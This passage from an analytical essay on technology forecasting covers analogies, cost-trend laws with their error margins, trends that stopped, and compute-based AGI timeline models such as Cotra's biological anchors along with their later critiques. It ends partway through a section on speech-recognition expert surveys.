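All these reviews grade forecasts that people had made for their own purposes, and few of those forecasters said which past cases they had in mind. An experiment can test the use of comparisons more directly. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions that people had made in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Those who used structured analogies, Green and Armstrong's procedure for listing and rating similar cases, were right 46% of the time.

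The most accurate experts, who were right 60% of the time, could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts more accurate. The experiment gives some support to the idea that disciplined comparisons are more accurate than casual ones, and that forecasters need to know the past cases well. But each expert chose from a short list of possible decisions, in a kind of conflict that had happened many times before. Someone forecasting when a new machine will work has no such list and may not have two similar cases to compare.

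## Extrapolating falling costs and rising performance

A forecaster who has twenty years of prices for a technology can use that record as the comparison instead of finding a similar technology. Researchers can test such forecasts far more thoroughly than most others by applying one rule to dozens of price records from many starting years, but few do. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) read 327 papers in full and kept only the 25 that described their data and methods clearly and checked the forecasts against figures the forecaster had held back.

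### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost after *t* years = cost now × e^(−*gt*)

Here *g* is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. If *g* is 0.10, the cost falls by almost 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

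Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer (no relation to Wilbur), linked cost to production instead of time in a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (units made so far)^(−*w*)

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated *w* at 0.38 for solar panels, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%.

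The two laws have different implications for policy. If costs fall just because time passes, nobody can speed up the fall. If they fall because manufacturers learn by making things, a government can make a technology cheap sooner by buying a lot of it while it is still expensive. But the laws give almost the same forecasts when production grows steadily. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if the logarithm of total production rises by *r* a year, then *g* = *w* × *r*. For solar panels *r* was 0.318, so Wright's law implies a yearly fall of 0.38 × 0.318, or 0.121, which matches the measured fall.

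In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Even the cost of beer fell at a roughly steady percentage rate, though far more slowly than that of computer chips. A formula that combined the two laws matched past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Each technology had only 10 to 39 years of data, so the extra variable mostly fitted random variation in past costs.

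Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would know. Production usually grew so steadily that knowing how many units had been made added little to knowing the year. Anyone who uses Wright's law to predict a date must first forecast production and decide which production to count. For electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* shows that the same learning rate can give quite different costs, depending on how much the modeller assumes that regions and designs learn from each other.

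The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more when production stops growing at its old rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible production scenarios.

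### How large the errors are

In Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*, the forecaster gets a margin of error as well as a trend. The method treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − *g* + shock

A shock, such as a jump in the price of a raw material, shifts the whole later path, because the next year's change starts from wherever the cost has got to. The standard deviation of the shocks is *K*. The forecaster measures *g* as the average yearly fall over the last *m* years and extends it from the latest cost. For a forecast *T* years ahead, the variance of the error in log cost is

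*K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

The *T* in the brackets represents future shocks, which add up each year. The *T*²/*m* represents the error in *g*, which the forecaster has measured from only *m* years of data. An error in the yearly rate throws the forecast off in proportion to the horizon, so the squared error grows with *T*².

Suppose the log of a cost has been falling by 0.10 a year, *K* is 0.15, and a forecaster with 20 years of data wants to look ten years ahead. The central forecast is that the cost will fall to e^(−1), or 37%, of today's. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or 0.34, and its square root, the typical error, is 0.58. That is a factor of 1.8 in cost, so the cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of ending up between 21% and 66% of today's. At a fall of 0.10 a year, this error also means missing the date at which the cost reaches some threshold by about six years. Even with unlimited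 data, the typical error would be 0.47 because of future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, most of them chemicals. Starting from every year with enough history, they measured *g* over the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. When they corrected for this, the formula matched the errors well. The correction raises the typical error in the example from 0.58 to 0.78, which is a factor of 2.2 in cost or nearly eight years. Lafond and colleagues later used a weaker correction, which would give about 0.68.

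The hindcasts probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs did not clearly fall over the whole record. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, but a forecaster partway through the record would not have known to leave it out. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil shock, which made the raw materials for many chemicals much more expensive. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, even the selected technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than predicted.

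The formula also shows why timelines are easier to predict for some technologies than for others. The error in years is the error in log cost divided by *g*, so when costs fall quickly, the predicted date can be accurate even if the price is hard to predict. The table applies the uncorrected formula to three technologies from the study, again with 20 years of data and a ten-year horizon.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | *K* | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
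|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 2.5 | 2 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 1.8 | 6 years |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | factor of 1.4 | about 15 years |

Aluminium's price is the most predictable of the technologies compared, but the date when it will reach a given price is the least predictable. This may partly explain why reviewers keep finding that forecasts about computing come true more often than others.

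One forecast in the study can now be checked. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the central forecast was that the cost would keep falling about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That trend implies about 30 cents in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical price of 26 cents for that year, in 2020 dollars. The difference is well within the margin of error.

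### Trends against experts

The large reviews of old forecasts left open whether extending trends is more accurate than asking experts, or only seems so because people extend trends on easier questions. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on the same questions about six energy technologies. It used Moore's law and Wright's law to produce forecasts from various past years, then compared these and forecasts collected from experts with the actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it.

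This is good evidence that trends have a real advantage, at least over short periods. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre. But six technologies from one industry are a small sample. Nearly all the forecasts from both methods were also too pessimistic, so trends may have done better only because they gave more optimistic forecasts in a decade of unusually fast progress.

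Extrapolating a long-term trend can also underestimate how fast costs will fall, as it would have for onshore wind in 2015. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compares a 2015 survey of experts with what happened in the following years and finds that costs fell faster than most of the experts had expected. Over about five years, the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate.

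The experts did much worse on batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The same paper uses Wright's law to project $27 in 2050. It estimates that the price falls 28% each time total production doubles, which means reaching $27 requires about four more doublings. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, those would take only six years, so the projected date depends almost entirely on how soon growth slows.

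Experts may be cautious partly for fear of ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told the business news site Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, although solar had already done that. Experts seem to be more useful when they rate a technology's characteristics than when they forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much customers needed it customised. Researchers then took the rate of cost decline from technologies with similar ratings. The resulting ranges overlapped between 83% and 100% with the actual costs of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power. This is effectively a reference class forecast, and it can be used for a technology that has no price record yet.

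Official forecasts of how much solar power countries would install were often much too low. The best-known come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by Koomey, describes a graph of the IEA's projections in one of its main scenarios. Each year's projection showed installations staying at about their current level. Installations then rose, and the next projection started from the higher level but was flat again. According to pv magazine, a study of every World Energy Outlook the IEA published between 1993 and 2022 found that it had underestimated solar growth throughout. The study also found that the IEA had projected total energy demand, which changes slowly, fairly accurately, so its solar errors were not simply due to poor forecasting in general.

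Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts of solar costs with about 570 scenarios from 13 climate models and found that 85% of the scenarios put the cost above their central forecast. Many of those scenarios started from outdated prices that were too high. When the researchers corrected the starting prices, most of the scenarios agreed with their forecasts.

Extending the growth of solar energy can also produce forecasts that are too high. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing exponentially, it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. At the end of 2026 its share is still far below that. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path, and the record since then supports them. *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that the agency expects about 3.6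 terawatts of new solar between 2025 and 2030, which would keep annual additions near their 2025 level. This resembles the agency's earlier flat forecasts, but growth does have to slow at some point.

### Trends that ended

In 1978 Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz (five million cycles a second). In 2004 the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years. Extending that trend gives more than 600 gigahertz in 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 gigahertz. If clock speeds had been as noisy as solar prices, an error this large would be nearly four standard deviations, even after correcting for autocorrelation. A random walk with constant drift allows for random shocks but not for a permanent change in the drift.

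Engineers foresaw the end of rising clock speeds. For decades, smaller transistors had also needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without producing more heat per unit area. By the early 2000s, small transistors were leaking too much current for the voltage to keep falling. Intel's Patrick Gelsinger told a conference in 2001 that if designs did not change, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Intel still planned a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which it cancelled in 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Extending the trend in transistor counts from 2004 would have produced a good forecast, but extending the trend in clock speed would have produced one 100 times too high.

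The speed of airliners also stopped rising. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at nearly 600. At that rate of improvement, today's airliners would fly at more than 10,000 miles an hour, but they fly at about the speed of the 707. Aerodynamicists already knew in the 1940s that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, but military pilots were soon flying at twice that speed, and in the 1960s governments and airlines expected passengers to fly supersonic too. Concorde did carry passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel per passenger to compete with ordinary jets, and its sonic boom kept it from flying fast over land. Forecasting airliner speeds therefore required judging how much passengers would pay to save a few hours, as well as knowing the physics.

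A forecaster could not have foreseen the limit from the speed record alone in either case. They had to look at heat, drag or fuel and judge whether engineers would find a way around the problem, as they often had before. Gambhir (2021) adds that material shortages can also stop costs from falling.

A more systematic way to look for a limit on falling costs is to forecast each part of the cost separately, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did for wind and solar power. The price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. Manufacturers made wind power cheaper partly by building bigger turbines, which are harder to put up. If turbines and other costs each made up half of the total, the total would at first fall by about 2% a year. Extending that trend for 50 years would give 37%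 of the original cost. Forecasting the two parts separately gives 57%, and the total could never fall below 50%. For real wind farms, the researchers estimate a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect no such floor for solar, because panels and installation have both become about 12% cheaper every year.

Some forecasters instead expect performance to follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a limit. The fast part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential trend, so data from before progress slows can't show where the limit is. The S-curve may also be the wrong shape. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, an earlier study of 14 technologies found a series of steps with long flat stretches between them. Their own data on 1.7 million electronic components show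 a similar pattern. Across 29 measures of performance, 78% of the bursts of major progress lasted a single year, though they counted only yearly gains of more than about 26%, which favours short bursts. When they tried to predict the next burst, adding data about competing products and manufacturers did not improve on forecasts based only on past advances.

A flat stretch may therefore be a pause in the trend or the end of it, and solar power could now be in either. Large solar plants produced electricity at an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, up from $43 the year before, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. The International Renewable Energy Agency expects the cost of installing solar to fall by about 40% between 2026 and 2035, as SolarQuarter (2026) reports. A continued fall of 12% a year would cut that cost by about 70% over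 the same period. One flat year is not evidence against the trend, because such years should be common with a *K* of 0.15. Solar prices had also risen shortly before Nagy and colleagues made their forecast, and they correctly treated the rise as temporary.

### What a falling cost leaves open

Even a perfect cost forecast predicts only when people will be able to afford a technology. The forecaster must still judge how cheap it has to be to matter and what people could do with it at that price. Nagy and colleagues compared their solar forecast with coal power at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and noted that the solar figure left out storage. A city needs electricity after dark, so when it could rely on solar also depends on the price of batteries, which has its own trend. Installed battery storage cost almost 95% less in 2025 than in 2010, according to SolarQuarter. Widespread use also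 depends on factors that price records don't include. Quartz reported in 2021 that solar and wind had become cheap faster than experts expected but that adoption had lagged, partly because of politics and opposition from established energy companies.

Cost trends reveal even less about timelines when they track an input to something nobody has made yet. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than that of any other technology, by more than half every year. A forecaster could use that trend to estimate when a hospital could afford to sequence a patient's genome, but not which diseases its doctors could then treat. Forecasters who use chip prices to estimate when AGI will arrive have the same problem.

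## Predicting machine ability from computing power

The computing-power argument expects a machine ability once developers can afford the computation it requires. If the affordable amount grows by a factor of *g* every year:

years to wait = log(required computation ÷ computation affordable now) ÷ log *g*

Suppose an ability needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford today. If the affordable amount doubles every year, the wait is 20 years. If it grows by 50% a year, the wait is 34 years. Price records can help estimate the growth rate, but the forecaster needs another source for the amount of computation required.

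### Chess

Games test the argument well because a match has a winner and a date. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), a separate review of early AI forecasts, reports that some of Simon's colleagues expected great chess playing to reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after Simon's prediction, which gives a time ratio of 4. Computers had barely begun to play full games in 1957, so Simon had no trend in their performance to extrapolate.

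By the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, a co-designer of the chess machine Belle, had made versions of it that looked different distances ahead play each other. Looking one turn further ahead added roughly 200 points to Belle's rating and took about six times as much searching. In 1983 Belle was rated about 2,250 and the world champion, Anatoly Karpov, about 2,700. At that rate, a machine would need to look 2.25 turns further ahead to close the gap, which would take about 56 times as much searching. If computer speeds doubled every 18 to 24 months, a machine would reach Karpov's rating between 1992 and 1995.

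This hindcast is only two to five years early, but its estimate of the required computation was much too low. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, 1,250 times as many. An earlier version of Deep Blue, running at about half that speed, lost to Kasparov in 1996. IBM's custom chips improved faster than the assumed trend, which offset most of the error's effect on the predicted date.

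Two forecasts from 1990 used curves of this kind. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil extended the rise in computers' chess ratings and correctly expected a machine to beat the best human by the end of the decade. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, who were building the machine that became Deep Blue, calculated in *Scientific American* that searching a billion positions a second would give it a rating hundreds of points above Kasparov's. They thought it might win as soon as 1992. The win took seven years instead of two, and the machine never reached a billion positions a second. Hsu's team knew far more about the machine than Kurzweil did, but they misjudged how long it would take to build, much like the textbook team in Kahneman's story.

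### Go

The board game Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the searching by about 16 instead of six. In the summer of 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Both forecasts have time ratios (actual time divided by predicted time) of about 0.2, although Coulom had far more information.

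AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Its neural networks had learned which moves to consider and which positions were good by training on human games and on games against itself. More computation helped to train the networks, but a forecaster who scaled up the computation needed for chess to account for Go's extra moves would have estimated the computation for a method AlphaGo didn't use. The computation required depends on the method as well as the task, so a better method can bring forward the date a machine masters a task by decades.

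### Hardware as powerful as a brain

For general intelligence, forecasters have no rating to extend, so some have used the brain's computing power to estimate what a machine would need. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that rate before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both came early, and by 2017 Nvidia was selling a graphics card with that capacity for $699. In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate to 100 trillion and predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. A $999 card released in 2025 performs about 56 trillion operations a second, so this forecast was also close.

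In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20,000 trillion operations a second and predicted that a $4,000 device would match it in 2019. Even after adjusting for inflation, $4,000 bought less than a hundredth of that capacity in 2019. The trend in computing failed less badly than this shortfall suggests, because his estimate for the brain was 200 times Moravec's later one. At one doubling every two years, computers would take 15 years to make up that difference.

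Moravec predicted well when hardware would reach his threshold, but computers did not start to think like people when they reached it. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, attributes this to confusing the computation needed to run a trained system with the much larger amount needed to train it. A machine that matches the brain's computing speed can at best run a mind that someone has already designed and trained. People take years to learn, and their brains are already the product of evolution.

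### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra focused on training. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a single AI model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists what Cotra called biological anchors, which are possible values for the number of operations needed to train such a model with 2020 methods.

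| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, learning from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, learning from medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, learning from long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
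| All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. For the human lifetime anchor, Cotra set the median in the table far above the raw figure, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low requirement would imply that some existing systems should already have been transformative.

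The three brain-sized networks have 65% of the weight. Cotra took the brain's processing rate, assumed that the network would have the same ratio of parameters (adjustable numbers) to processing rate as existing networks, and used patterns measured in machine learning to estimate how much data it would need. That amount also depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change to the system has improved it. Reading a sentence is enough to test the system on a true-or-false question about it, but a system learning to plan a long project might need months of experience to get one useful signal. Cotra considered times from one second to about 30 years and called this the largest source of uncertainty.

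The other half of the model projects how much training computation developers can afford, multiplied by gains from better algorithms. Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy calls this product effective compute. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result about every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output.

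The model in Cotra's *Draft Report on AI Timelines* gave an 8% chance that the required computation would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra warned that many of the inputs were still uncertain.

### How the inputs turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about some of the same quantities. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and the median moved to about 2090. The table compares both sets of inputs with later estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI data in *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a recalculation of Davidson's model.

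| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $400 million (GPT-4.5, 2025) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 years, after 2025 | 8.4 years | 9 months |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |

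Cotra was closer on the first three inputs and the superforecasters on the last. The questions did not match exactly, since the tournament's were about retail chips and one image-recognition test. Still, the superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and missed the cost of the largest training run by a factor of more than ten. Many of them had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, whereas Cotra had considered how much companies would be willing to pay.

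Spending has continued to outpace Cotra's projection. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover much more than one training run, but they show no sign of the slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025. They can't keep growing this fast for long, because at this rate Anthropic's spending alone would pass 1% of US output in 2028.

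The forecast's largest error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that better algorithms had made training about three times as efficient each year, while the forecast had assumed 1.3 times. Cotra had relied mainly on one study, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months, falling 44-fold in seven years. Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test with a clear score. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains, and the image test was an easy one.

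Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year and that it grew 10.7 times. The 3.6 figure is doubtful, because the essay also gives it as the measured growth in physical computation, before any gain from algorithms. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5 times a year, and *Takeoff Speeds Update* gives 2.5 for Davidson's original model and 12 for measured growth. Depending on which pair of numbers is right, algorithms explain between about half and three-quarters of the gap between expected and measured growth, on a logarithmic scale.

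In 2020 the gap between the largest training run and a middling anchor was about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Dividing by the growth rate gives these dates:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

In Cotra's model, growth in effective compute slows after spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s. Spending then grows only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. Effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and each further order of magnitude takes four years. This slowdown is one reason why the model's median is 2052 and not 2042.

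Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with corrected growth rates. According to *Takeoff Speeds Update*, correcting the rates alone only moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The author concedes that this percentage is hard to ground in data. The 2030 date therefore depends on a guess about how close AI already is to AGI, as well as on measured growth rates.

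### The objections

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that nobody could learn the required computation from biology, and that researchers would find methods of using computation that the model did not include. Alexander replied in the retrospective that progress had mostly followed the measured trends and that no such method had appeared, although Yudkowsky had been right to expect a date well before 2050. The closest candidate was the 2024 models that use extra computation to reason before they answer.

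Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that this was exactly the sort of thing he had meant. He had written in 2021 that "even a relatively small paradigm shift" would break the calculation, and he says he kept the details to himself to avoid drawing attention to them. His general warning was correct and on record, but a technique he didn't name can't be scored as a prediction. The new technique also doesn't explain most of Cotra's error. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate, published in December 2022, well before reasoning models appeared, that better algorithms were halving the required computation every nine months.

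The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue, since if computation keeps getting cheaper forever, it will eventually be enough for almost anything. Alexander replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when that will happen, and that AI seems likely to arrive before the trend in chips breaks. The measurements support this reply. At 35% a year, cheaper hardware accounts for only about an eighth of the recent growth in effective compute, and the rest comes from spending and algorithms. But Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on a single study of image recognition and deserved little trust, and that forecast was the input that failed.

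Others criticised how the model handled uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for how fast algorithms and prices would improve, and that a range would have been more honest. A range would have moved some of the probability to much earlier dates. Changing the inputs could also change the answer a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, put in his preferred values and got about 2030.

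The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries about this flexibility and suggests that social pressure may have settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, he argues, she might have changed another input to keep the date respectable. As evidence that the model had room for adjustment, Ngo notes that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median to 2040, listed several changes to it. Alexander thinks this unlikely because hardly any other data on algorithms existed in 2020 and the other inputs were roughly right, but one forecast is not enough to settle the disagreement.

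The most damaging later criticism concerns the starting point. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* later highlighted, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they reveal little about the algorithms of any particular year. This matters more the faster algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, a 20-year mistake about the starting point amounts to more than nine orders of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph also noticed that the study Cotra used for the pace of algorithmic progress had included other tasks, on which the time for the required computation to halve ranged from 25 days to six months.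 One reply was that Cotra had also compared animals' abilities with their numbers of neurons, which would be less open to the criticism of the starting point.

### From computation to ability

Most of what the retrospective confirmed concerns inputs. Developers spent enormous sums, chips got cheaper, and training results improved steadily with effective compute. These findings don't confirm that a model trained with 10³⁴ operations, or any other number, would transform the world.

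The human lifetime anchor has been partly tested. *Takeoff Speeds Update* estimates that the strongest models of late 2024 were trained with the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations using 2022 algorithms. Cotra used 2020 algorithms as the baseline, which makes this about 10²⁸, the median estimate for the lifetime anchor. At the measured growth rate, the total would reach about 10³⁰ by the end of 2026. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime estimate was probably too low. Cotra suspected this and gave it only 5% of the weight.

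If effective compute kept growing 10.7 times a year, it would reach the short-task anchor in about 2028, the medium one in 2031, the long one in 2033 and even the evolution anchor in 2037. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in the estimated compute requirement would change the predicted date by only three years. But *Takeoff Speeds Update* predicts that growth in physical computation will slow by about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth then fell to 1.8 times a year, the same difference would change the date by 12 years. The choice of anchor therefore matters much more if AGI doesn't arrive during the present boom.

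Some people doubt that any of the anchors measures the right thing. The reviewer who wrote *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* argues in a comment that the brain may contain a good deal of "special sauce", meaning some design that researchers have not found, and that uncertainty about how much could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Someone who thinks there is a lot of it has little reason to change their mind when data centres grow on schedule. In 1983, a forecaster could work out how many rating points chess programs still needed to match champions, because both were rated on similar scales. AI has no such scale for general ability. The nearest substitute is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and forecasters disagree about how long those tasks would have to be for a system to count as AGI.

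## Speech recognition

Speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, has a standard score for comparing machines with people, unlike general intelligence. In five surveys since 1997, speech researchers have also predicted when the same list of events would happen, so we can test trend extrapolation against expert opinion on the same question.

The score is the word error rate. A grader compares the machine's transcript with a correct one, counts the wrong words (*S*), the extra words (*I*) and the missing words (*D*), and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (*N*):

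word error rate = (*S* + *I* + *D*) / *N*

If the transcript of a 200-word conversation has six wrong words, two extra ones and four missing ones, its word error rate is 6%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, by Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, describes a 2006 demonstration in which a Microsoft manager dictated "Dear Mom" and the computer's text began "Dear Aunt, let's set". That is one wrong word and two extra ones against a correct text of two words, or 150%. The measure also gives every error the same weight, so missing an "um" counts as much as missing a "not".

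### Pierce's critique

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". Furui (2015), in an article of the same name, explains that Pierce thought general-purpose recognition was a long way off and research on it a waste of money. Pierce argued that people hear only part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. For example, a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. He concluded that a general-purpose machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

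Pierce gave no date, so his forecast has no time ratio. He was right that the wait would be long, since machines took another 47 years to match human transcribers on ordinary telephone conversation, but he was less right about the reason. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that other researchers in the early 1970s also thought that using higher-level knowledge of language might require breakthroughs in AI. The field instead advanced with hidden Markov models, fairly simple statistical models that learn from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another.

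Raj Reddy, who co-wrote that article, predicted in 1976 that within ten years someone could build a $20,000 system that recognised connected speech. The first commercial programs for continuous dictation went on sale in 1997, and IBM charged $99 for one of them. If those programs count, the wait was about twice as long as Reddy predicted, but the price was far lower.

### Five surveys of researchers

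In 1997 Moore asked the 180 people at a workshop for leading speech researchers to write down the year they expected each of twelve statements about the future to become true, or to mark it "never". He repeated the survey every six years, later with Ricard Marxer, keeping the original statements and adding others, for a total of 30. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the answers from all five surveys.

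| Survey | Respondents | Median date, all twelve statements | Years ahead | Median date, transcription as accurate as a person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 2020 |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 2030 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 2035 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 2030 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2030 |

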